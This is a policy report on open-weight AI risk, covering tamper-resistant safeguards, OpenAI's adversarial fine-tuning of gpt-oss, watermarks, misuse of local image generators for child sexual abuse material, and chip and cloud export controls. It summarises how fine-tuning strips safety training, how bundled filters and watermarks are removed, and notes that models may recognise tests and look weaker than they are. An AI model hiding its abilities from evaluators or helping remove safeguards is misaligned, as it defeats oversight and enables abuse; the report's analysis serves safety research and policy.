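Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, the most expensive stage, so many researchers have looked for a safeguard that developers can add to a finished model. Some methods are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour if an attacker trains it further. Others let it learn the behaviour but are designed to make its general ability collapse at the same time, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

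Designers often reported early on that their methods survived thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of expert opinion, gives the same figure.

Designers of these safeguards had usually tested them against one fixed attack. In an earlier study, Qi and colleagues changed details of the attack on two well-known methods, down to the random numbers used, and overturned the original conclusions. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, kept the attack unchanged but ran it for longer. They tested six defences on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

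Some of the defences helped. One kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models, and in some other runs the attack also damaged the model's general ability. But the developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the weights and then decide how long to train. A test of fixed length can therefore show how much a defence delays an attacker, but not that the defence will last.

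The field also lacks a common test. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", in which researchers use different attacks and measures. Its own test applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Without a shared standard, a developer could pick a mild attack and advertise that its model withstood it.

The same caution applies to *Deep Ignorance*, because the people who designed the filter also designed the attacks. They tried several kinds and published their models, so other researchers can try stronger attacks. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same people, accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. A developer can only hope to make that training too expensive for most attackers.

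### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Since safeguards can fail, a developer should find out what its model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

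The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They trained one version further on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. Then they compared these versions with OpenAI's own o3, a hosted model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, o3 beat the retrained gpt-oss on three of OpenAI's four tests and trailed it by one point on the fourth. The two models did about equally well on outside tests done with help from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. The retrained model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but often only by a little. In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. No model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

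OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used the results. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach the level it calls High, at which a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological threat or significantly increase the danger of cyberattacks. Its internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

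The second comparison was uneven because the researchers did not retrain the rival models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so the comparison erred on the side of caution. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it seems because, although OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, by then it had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

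The study also produced a result that seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology data before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The likeliest explanation is that halving the data is much milder than removing it, because the texts overlap and the remaining half still covers most of the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on the method, and complain that developers publish too little to compare methods.

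### The worst-case test in late 2026

OpenAI's testing procedure still makes sense, and a government that reviews releases could ask for the results. But in March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The standard for passing is outdated. OpenAI could point out that even the retrained gpt-oss stayed below High, but today's best open models have probably reached that level in biology, since closed models did so in mid-2025 and open models trail them by months. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach it. A developer that repeated the study now would need to decide in advance what to do if its retrained model reached High.

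Under the framework by Tse and colleagues, a developer may publish the weights freely if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for altered versions. If the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, the developer should limit access or release in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer must stop the release. Z.ai's support for the framework is notable because the company makes its money in a market that rewards open releases. The middle category is the weak point, because a staged release that ends with a public download only delays when people can remove the safeguards.

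A new model can now pass more easily when its risk is compared with that of existing open models, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has raised the baseline. A fair comparison requires retraining the existing models, which would make the new one look even safer. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because small increases in risk add up over many releases. With the higher baseline, a fixed limit on risk matters more now than it did for gpt-oss.

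The findings about hacking are out of date for a different reason. Gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with tasks, and newer models have improved at all three. K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so an open model can now be a serious hacking tool before anyone trains it for harm. Developers should test the released version as thoroughly as the altered one.

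Wallace and colleagues also gave their model only simple tools and did not test whether it could speed up AI research, because they thought it was far from dangerous in that area. A developer today would have to re-examine both choices. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's tools or autonomy change. They add that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look weak. The developer also needs to leave a margin for tools that others build after release.

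A model's size gives some protection. Retraining a model as large as K3 takes many expensive servers and people who know how to use them, so fewer attackers could do it than could retrain gpt-oss. But if one of them publishes the altered model, others can use it without retraining it themselves. They would still need costly hardware to run it, which is probably one reason 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' survey were models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

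### Watermarks and bundled filters

Some developers add safeguards that identify a model's output or screen it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text that a detector can recognise. The program that runs the model usually adds it by slightly favouring some words over others. A hosted provider can watermark every answer, but someone who runs the model locally can use a program that leaves the watermark out. Researchers have also put watermarks into the model's weights. These are harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues say that further training or editing can still remove them.

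A watermark helps mainly when the user has no reason to remove it. A newspaper can use one to label its AI-generated text, and researchers can use it to study how AI text spreads. The absence of a watermark is not evidence that a person wrote the text, because a fraudster would have removed it. A platform that treated unmarked text as human-written would be easier to deceive than one with no detector.

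Watermarks can also identify a model instead of its output. If a company builds a product on a model and breaks the licence, a mark in the weights can help the model's developer prove where the model came from. Such marks and direct comparisons of weights could also help Hugging Face find altered copies uploaded under new names. Both methods require access to the weights or at least to the model's answers, so neither can detect a copy that stays on a private machine.

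The filters that developers ship with a model also depend on the user's cooperation. They are still worth shipping, because a small company building a homework helper may have no safety staff and would otherwise have to write its own filter. The company wants the filter to work, since a harmful answer could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

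## Image generators run at home and child sexual abuse material

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from August 2022, came with a filter that blocked explicit pictures. People who ran the model at home could switch the filter off, and some of them used the model to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Governments, charities and police have now been fighting this misuse, which no provider can see, for about four years, longer than for any other open-weight model.

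### Why offenders use local models

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes what offenders tell each other about AI tools. The foundation is a British charity legally permitted to examine abuse images so that it can get them removed from the internet, and its analysts read the dark-web forums where offenders trade them. Some forums warn members against hosted generators such as xAI's Grok Imagine and ban people who try to use them. Members fear that a company will keep records and that someone could trace the images to them.

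Offenders can also retrain a local model, often producing a small add-on file that adapts a general model to a particular person or kind of image. These files are easy to copy and work without an internet connection. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 customised models on one forum, including some that offenders had trained on pictures of known victims.

Forum members take unusual care to avoid the police, so their habits may not be typical. Teenagers who make fake nude pictures of classmates tend to use whatever app is easiest to find. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps. Closing a hosted app could prevent much of the abuse by teenagers without affecting forum members.

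### Counting the images

The foundation's analysts assess webpages that the public reports or that they find themselves. The British government announcement *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (DSIT, 2025) explains that they count both webpages and individual images, and that a webpage needs only one confirmed image to count. The counts of individual images and videos have covered different things over the years.

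| Period | What the foundation counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Illegal AI images among 11,108 it examined from one dark-web forum | 2,978 |
| 2024 | Realistic AI images and videos from all its work | About 7,000, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | Realistic AI images and videos from all its work | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
| January to June 2026 | AI images | 6,310 |

The 2024 total is calculated from the 14% rise to 8,029 in 2025 reported in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Other measures changed very differently in 2025. The number of webpages rose from 193 to 491, according to the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Videos went from almost none to thousands, while still images fell by about a third. Still images then rose sharply, and the foundation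 found more in the first half of 2026 than the 4,512 it had found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

One prolific offender can change these totals. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that some creators produce large sets of images of the same child, so the number of images does not show how many children are depicted. The totals also depend on where and how hard analysts search.

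Recognising AI images is becoming harder too. Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026) reports that analysts look for obvious mistakes in a picture, among other signs. The foundation's chief executive writes that analysts can often identify a synthetic image only because they know the victim and that the event never happened. As generators make fewer mistakes, analysts will probably count more AI images as photographs.

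AI images are still a small part of the problem. In 2025 the foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of CSAM of all kinds, and 491 of them, about one in 630, included realistic AI images. But the foundation can count only material shared where an analyst could find it, which excludes files on offline devices and in encrypted private exchanges. It therefore cannot tell from its counts how many people make images at home or which generator they used.

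### Cleaning the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that the German non-profit LAION had gathered from the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the list, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used the dataset's safety scores to select links to images that were probably explicit. Software then compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images. A Canadian child protection centre helped verify the results. The audit found 3,226 entries suspected of linking to abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

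That is about one entry in 1.8 million, though Thiel expected the true number to be higher because many links no longer worked and fingerprints identify only known images. He was cautious about how much these entries had affected the models. Image models can combine things they learned separately, so removing every illegal picture from the training data would not remove their ability to generate such material. Cleaning the data was still worthwhile because nobody should train a product on pictures of a child's abuse.

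LAION withdrew the dataset when the audit appeared. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection groups. It also gave people who held the old dataset a way to clean their copies. Neither step changed the models developers had already trained.

Thiel had also urged websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a lightly filtered version from 2022. Runway, one of the companies behind it, deleted its copy from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024 and described this as retiring old research models, but other people's copies remained available. The model takes up only a few gigabytes and runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its size is not a barrier to misuse as it is with Kimi K3.

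Stability AI had already tried to replace Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, but many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. AISI hopes that a safer replacement will make an older model obsolete, which is reasonable to expect for most users but not for people who want what the developer removed.

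### Pressure on Civitai

Many people who customise image models, usually for legal purposes, get their add-on files from the American website Civitai. In December 2023 OctoML, whose servers ran Civitai's image generator, stopped working with the site after the news outlet 404 Media reported that the generator could produce images that might count as child pornography. Civitai later joined OpenAI, Google and other companies in a public commitment to keep CSAM out of generative AI.

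Payment companies had more influence. In April 2025 Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content to satisfy them, but its card processor stopped serving it the following month anyway. Civitai then banned models designed to imitate real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of this kind, nearly all depicting women. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded almost 15 million times.

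404 Media found that within two months of the ban, users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is a small share of what Civitai had hosted, so the ban probably made such models harder to find, at least for casual users. But nobody seems to have measured its effect on CSAM.

Payment companies can act within days and without a court order. They can also push a website into removing legal material, and the people who made it have nowhere to appeal. The companies only have influence over sites that want their business. The dark-web forum with 202 models does not depend on card payments, and the foundation quotes one seller who accepted only cryptocurrency.

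### The British offence and the European ban

British law already banned making, possessing and sharing AI-generated abuse images, but not the models that offenders had adapted to make them. In England and Wales, Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a tool "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them, with a maximum sentence of five years. A tool can be a program, a data file or an online service, so add-on files are covered. Similar sections apply to Scotland and Northern Ireland.

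A person has a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. A website operator that stores a user's file commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. The offence had still not taken effect in August. Only some parts of the Act began on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF.

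The offence does not target developers of general models, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The difficult cases involve models that are neither general nor trained by an offender on abuse images. If someone trains an add-on file on a child's ordinary holiday photographs, prosecutors will have to prove what the file was for, perhaps from messages or from other files on the same computer.

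For local use, the main benefit of the offence is that police who seize a computer can charge its owner with possessing the tool even if the owner has deleted the pictures. The offence does little to help police work out which computer to seize. The same Act lets border officers make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it holds abuse images. Software then takes about 15 seconds to compare the files with a police database of known images. A picture generated at home and never shared will not be in that database, so the scan will miss it. Police could add the fingerprints of widely traded models, but these would be as easy to evade as a fingerprint of K3.

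Ministers can also authorise organisations to possess these tools for testing. The foundation wants independent testing before companies release their models.

The European Union's ban focuses on companies. It has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers CSAM and realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, prohibits companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. They also may not sell or release a general system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably produces the material "without requiring significant technical modification". The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

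How this applies to open weights depends largely on what counts as a significant modification. Switching off a bundled filter surely doesn't count, so a developer that relies on one is taking a risk. Training an add-on file changes what the model can do, but it has become so easy that a regulator could call it ordinary use. Under the regulation, a company's duty to correct misuse depends on how it distributed the system, with open-source releases given as an example. It is also unclear whether the rules cover bare weights, because under the AI Act a model is one component of an AI system. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

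The ban also covers using a system to make the material, but only when a "deployer" does it. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes abuse images at home for private use therefore probably falls outside the ban, and police have to rely on national criminal law. A proposed EU directive would make it a crime to create or possess models designed for CSAM, but governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating it when the foundation published its report in March.

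### How police found the offenders

Danish police led Operation Cumberland, the largest early case against AI-generated CSAM. In November 2024 they arrested a Danish man who ran a website for images he had made with AI. Users around the world paid a small sum online for a password. By the time Europol, the EU's police agency, announced the operation in February 2025, police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 people, searched 33 homes and seized 173 devices.

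No AI company was watching the models in the cases below, so police needed some other lead.

| Case | What led police to the suspect |
|---|---|
| Operation Cumberland | The man ran a website that sold access to his images, and police then pursued its users |
| Steven Anderegg, Wisconsin | Instagram reported his account for sending images to a 15-year-old boy |
| Hugh Nelson, England | He offered to sell his work to an undercover officer in a chatroom |
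| An Alaska man, whom 404 Media reported on | He told police about another man's CSAM, and agents searched his phone with his consent |

The first three cases began with someone sharing or selling images. In the fourth, a man had reported another person, and the search reportedly led agents to evidence that he had offered to make material for that person, and then to AI-generated images on his own devices. Nelson, who received an 18-year sentence in October 2024, had used commercial 3D software with an AI feature to alter photographs of real children that customers sent him.

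Four cases cannot show how most offenders behave, and they are a biased sample because police mainly learn about people who share images. An offender who downloads a general model, makes images and shows them to nobody creates no tip and no payment record. Police might still find the images if they seize the computer for another reason or if a relative sees the screen. A traveller who refuses a border scan also risks arrest and a full examination of the device. Existing enforcement can deter people from sharing, but these discoveries depend so heavily on chance that an isolated user has little reason to expect detection.

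### *United States v. Anderegg*

Anderegg's case also tested whether the American government may punish someone for private possession. Investigators found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them depicting child sexual abuse, according to The Independent. Prosecutors allege he made them with Stable Diffusion. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with sending obscene material to a child.

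In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge against Steven Anderegg but not the others. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) explains that the court relied on two Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on virtual child pornography that covered images whether or not they were obscene. The Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had already rejected, in those two cases, every reason the government gave for punishing possession.

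The ruling protects only possession at home of images that do not depict a particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. It does not protect pictures of a neighbour's daughter or of a known abuse victim, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Most importantly for local models, it does not protect making the images, so a person who generates them at home can still face a production charge.

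In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, which covers several neighbouring states, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene drawn images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children are real or fictional. The two rulings are compatible because receiving obscene material and keeping it at home are different acts. In 1969 almost anyone with an obscene film had received it from someone else, so the government could prosecute the sale or the delivery. Someone who generates images locally doesn't receive them from anyone, so production may be the only act left to prosecute.

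Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one of the Seventh Circuit judges agreed that precedent decided the case but wrote that courts needed new guidance from the Supreme Court. Technology has weakened part of the 2002 decision. The government argued then that virtual images would make it hard to prosecute people for real ones, but the Court was unconvinced. Today even specialist analysts struggle to tell the two apart, and police can waste time searching for a child who does not exist.

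The government's other old argument, that such images encourage people to abuse children, still lacks good evidence for AI-generated images. The foundation cites a 2021 survey in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing CSAM. The respondents were anonymous dark web users, and the survey cannot show whether the images caused them to seek contact or whether synthetic images have the same effect.

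### Why other misuse is harder to police

Police have advantages here that they would lack against most other misuse of local models. The image is illegal in many countries, so prosecutors seldom have to prove what its owner planned to do with it. Code that breaks into a computer, by contrast, also has legitimate uses. The exception in *Anderegg* concerns only one charge in one part of the United States.

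An abuse image is easy to recognise as abuse, even when nobody can tell whether it is a photograph or generated. Platforms can scan for it, and once one copy is in a police database, software can find other copies. A conversation with a local chatbot about making a poison may leave no file, and any text it does leave could look like a chemistry student's notes.

Finally, many offenders share what they make, for money, status or access to other people's collections. Sharing can expose an offender, and police especially want to stop it because it causes much of the harm to the children in the pictures. By contrast, someone who uses a local model to plan an attack doesn't need to show its answers to anyone, so the first sign may be the attack itself.

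## Control through chips and rented computing

Someone who uses a model entirely in private still needs a machine to run it on. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need equipment that most people would have to rent. The companies that sell or rent this equipment can check their customers, so a government can restrict some private use without finding every copy of a model. How much it can restrict depends on how much hardware a dangerous model needs.

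### The hardware behind a private model

To generate text quickly, a computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Engineers often use two bytes per parameter but can compress each one to half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. The table also shows how many of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, are needed to hold the weights.

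| Model | Parameters | At two bytes each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical laptop model | 8 billion | 16 GB (one H100) | 4 GB (an ordinary laptop) |
| gpt-oss, larger version | 120 billion | 240 GB (3 H100s) | 60 GB (one H100) |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 640 GB (8 H100s) | 160 GB (2 H100s) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB (70 H100s) | 1,400 GB (18 H100s) |

These are minimum figures, because the machine also needs memory for the text it is working on. Cloud companies often rent out H100s in servers of eight, so a customer would need three servers, or 24 chips, for the compressed version of K3. Rental prices vary, but at $3 an hour per chip the three servers would cost $72 an hour, which is about $1,700 a day or $52,000 a month. Buying the chips at $30,000 each would cost $720,000. These prices would put off a curious teenager, but a criminal gang could easily afford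 a day's rental.

People who can accept slow output do not need AI chips. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, enough for the compressed GLM-5.3. An ordinary server with 1.5 terabytes of standard memory can hold the compressed K3. It would run slowly because the server has to read every weight the model uses for each token. If K3 uses 100 billion of its weights per token, the server has to read 50 gigabytes each time, so one that reads 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most eight tokens a second. One person could hold a conversation at that speed, but an attacker who wanted K3 to search thousands of programs for flaws would need a much faster system.

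K3 is the only model in the table that still needs a data centre, and only for fast or large-scale work. Controls on AI chips don't cover ordinary servers.

### The Remote Access Rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. After the department tightened its chip rules in October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against controlling what American cloud companies rent to Chinese customers. It thought few Chinese organisations wanted this access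 and a control would push them toward foreign suppliers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its position with the Remote Access Rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual because the bureau normally writes its own. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

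The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign-based companies. The rule covers data centre customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The licence requirement applies to the chips, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

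If a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. Officials will decide each application on its merits. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the bureau does not consider a comparable threat.

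The rule defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million is about 760 chips of that generation. It would take fewer of the newest chips to reach the limit because each is faster. A company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites if those sites operate as one network.

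The rule covers running a model as well as training one, and the bureau gives both as reasons for it. In practice its licensing threshold exempts most private use of finished models, but a developer that wants to train a leading model abroad will need far more chips than the rule allows without a licence. A data centre could rent Chinese customers 760 H100s without a licence, enough to run about 30 compressed copies of K3. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about 11 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

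Removing a model's safeguards takes even less computing. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on up to 300 million tokens. If K3 uses 100 billion weights per token, training it on that many tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. This would take 760 H100s about ten minutes at the same 40% utilization, although preparing the data and setting up the machines would take much longer.

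The rule also doesn't cover most people who might misuse a model, such as a German fraudster who rents three servers in Frankfurt or an American who does the same in Ohio. It seems not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States either, since the bureau describes the restriction as applying to overseas data centres. In February 2026 Congress was considering a bill to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

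### Effects on the supply of open models

The Remote Access Rule could still affect local use by slowing the development of the next open-weight models. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the White House alleged that Moonshot had used restricted servers in Thailand. If Chinese developers have less computing power, they may publish weaker models or publish later. This would give defenders more time but would not affect K3.

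The rule is also meant to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now require a licence (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and further licence requirements.

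Early figures suggest that the rule has disrupted business. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by 5 December. Some of it may go ahead once companies have licences, so it is too early to call this lost computing power. But the figure suggests that CSET's judgment about low Chinese demand, though reasonable at the time, is out of date.

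SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may now train models in China and run them abroad. They would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing abroad for either purpose. But if a laboratory publishes its weights, a Singaporean company can download the model and use it to serve its own customers. The licence requirement would probably not apply, because the Singaporean company would not be providing computing power to a Chinese company. Open release would then give Chinese models a route to foreign customers that closed models lack.

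The United States also allows some sales of advanced chips to China itself, which weakens the Remote Access Rule. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), companies can apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers, up to half the number they sell in the United States. The buyer has to screen its customers for unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory checks each shipment before it leaves. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the January rule would permit sales of about 890,000 chips, more than a thousand times the number that triggers the Remote Access Rule.

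The January rule's conditions may also be hard to enforce. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that American officials will struggle to audit compliance once the chips are in China, and IAPS thinks controlling who uses the chips, or for what, is not feasible. If Chinese companies can buy hundreds of thousands of chips legally, restricting what they rent in Malaysia will probably delay their next models less than it otherwise would.

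### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule better suited to preventing private misuse. It would have required American companies that rent out computing, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The companies and resellers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

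Cloud companies objected to the cost. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty, although the identity checks were also based on an order he signed in 2021. As of December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Remote Access Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks customers | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
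| Customers of concern | All foreigners | Companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries, and their subsidiaries |
| Smallest rental covered | Any account | Computing power equal to about 760 H100s |
| Consequence | Identity on record; some training reported | A licence |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently never final | In force |

The 2024 proposal would have covered the German fraudster if an American company owned the servers in Frankfurt. It would not have covered the American in Ohio, though providers would have had to ask every customer some questions to find out who was foreign. Neither measure would identify someone who used a European or Asian provider for a small job.

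A cloud company usually knows who pays for a server, what internet address the customer connects from, and how many chips they use and for how long. It can see that a customer downloaded 1.4 terabytes from Hugging Face, which suggests a very large model. It may also be able to distinguish training from ordinary use, because training tends to keep all the chips busy at once while demand for answers rises and falls.

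None of this shows what the customer asked the model. A security company testing its own network and a gang preparing to attack a hospital could rent identical servers for the same weekend. Cloud companies do not normally monitor what customers do on their machines, and they may be unable to if the customer uses confidential computing, which encrypts data in the computer's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The H100 supports this technique, and a law firm or an attacker might insist on it to keep their data secret.

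If governments required cloud companies to inspect prompts, renting a private server would offer little more privacy than using a hosted model. Hospitals and law firms would lose the confidentiality they were paying for, and the companies would hold a large store of sensitive text that criminals could steal and police could demand. Attackers could avoid inspection by using a foreign provider or their own machines.

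Identity checks intrude much less on privacy and could still help the police. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, the provider can tell them who paid for it. A sensible rule might require anyone renting enough chips to run the largest models to verify their identity, and require a court order before the provider hands over the records. Criminals could still use stolen identities or break into somebody else's cloud account, and the records would then lead police to a victim, but this would at least take criminals an extra step.

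### Chips that report where they are

Customer checks depend on honest paperwork, and smugglers falsify it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025 while hiding their destination. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Chips that could prove their location would make such a scheme harder.

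Engineers can estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a message.

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, since the signal has to travel both ways. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in time. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, and delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away.

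This location check works only if the key stays in the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip that is not connected to the internet cannot answer. Officials could treat no response as suspicious, but a chip may also fail to respond because it is broken or because its laboratory keeps machines offline for security.

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips. It does not appear to have become law as of December 2026. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could estimate a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not. A compulsory check could cost Nvidia sales, since Chinese officials had already summoned the company in July 2025 over alleged backdoors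 in a chip it sold in China.

Even a perfect location check would only help enforce rules about where chips may go. It would not show which model a chip was running or detect misuse of a model in a permitted country.

### Gomes's case for hardware-level governance

Gomes wants developers to distribute weights widely and chips to enforce safety rules, a much larger role than reporting their location. He prefers this to two other arrangements. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects users to move to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where officials see even less. If governments offer subsidised access to monitored cloud services, he expects more people to stay where auditors can check them.

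The central mechanism is attestation, in which a secure part of the chip records which software is running and signs the record so outsiders can verify it without trusting the owner. Gomes suggests using attestation to log training runs and limiting how much computing a chip will do for software it cannot verify. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would help supervise the system. He also wants safety tests before release and legal liability for misuse, because he does not expect hardware alone to be enough.

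Gomes's case for keeping weights available is strongest for countries with little computing power of their own. He cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI uses. China and the United States had nearly as many regions with such chips as the rest of the world combined. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District. Seven months after his paper, the Remote Access Rule listed Brazil among the countries that need a licence. Brazilian organisations that cannot get enough chips to train their own models can still adapt an open one.

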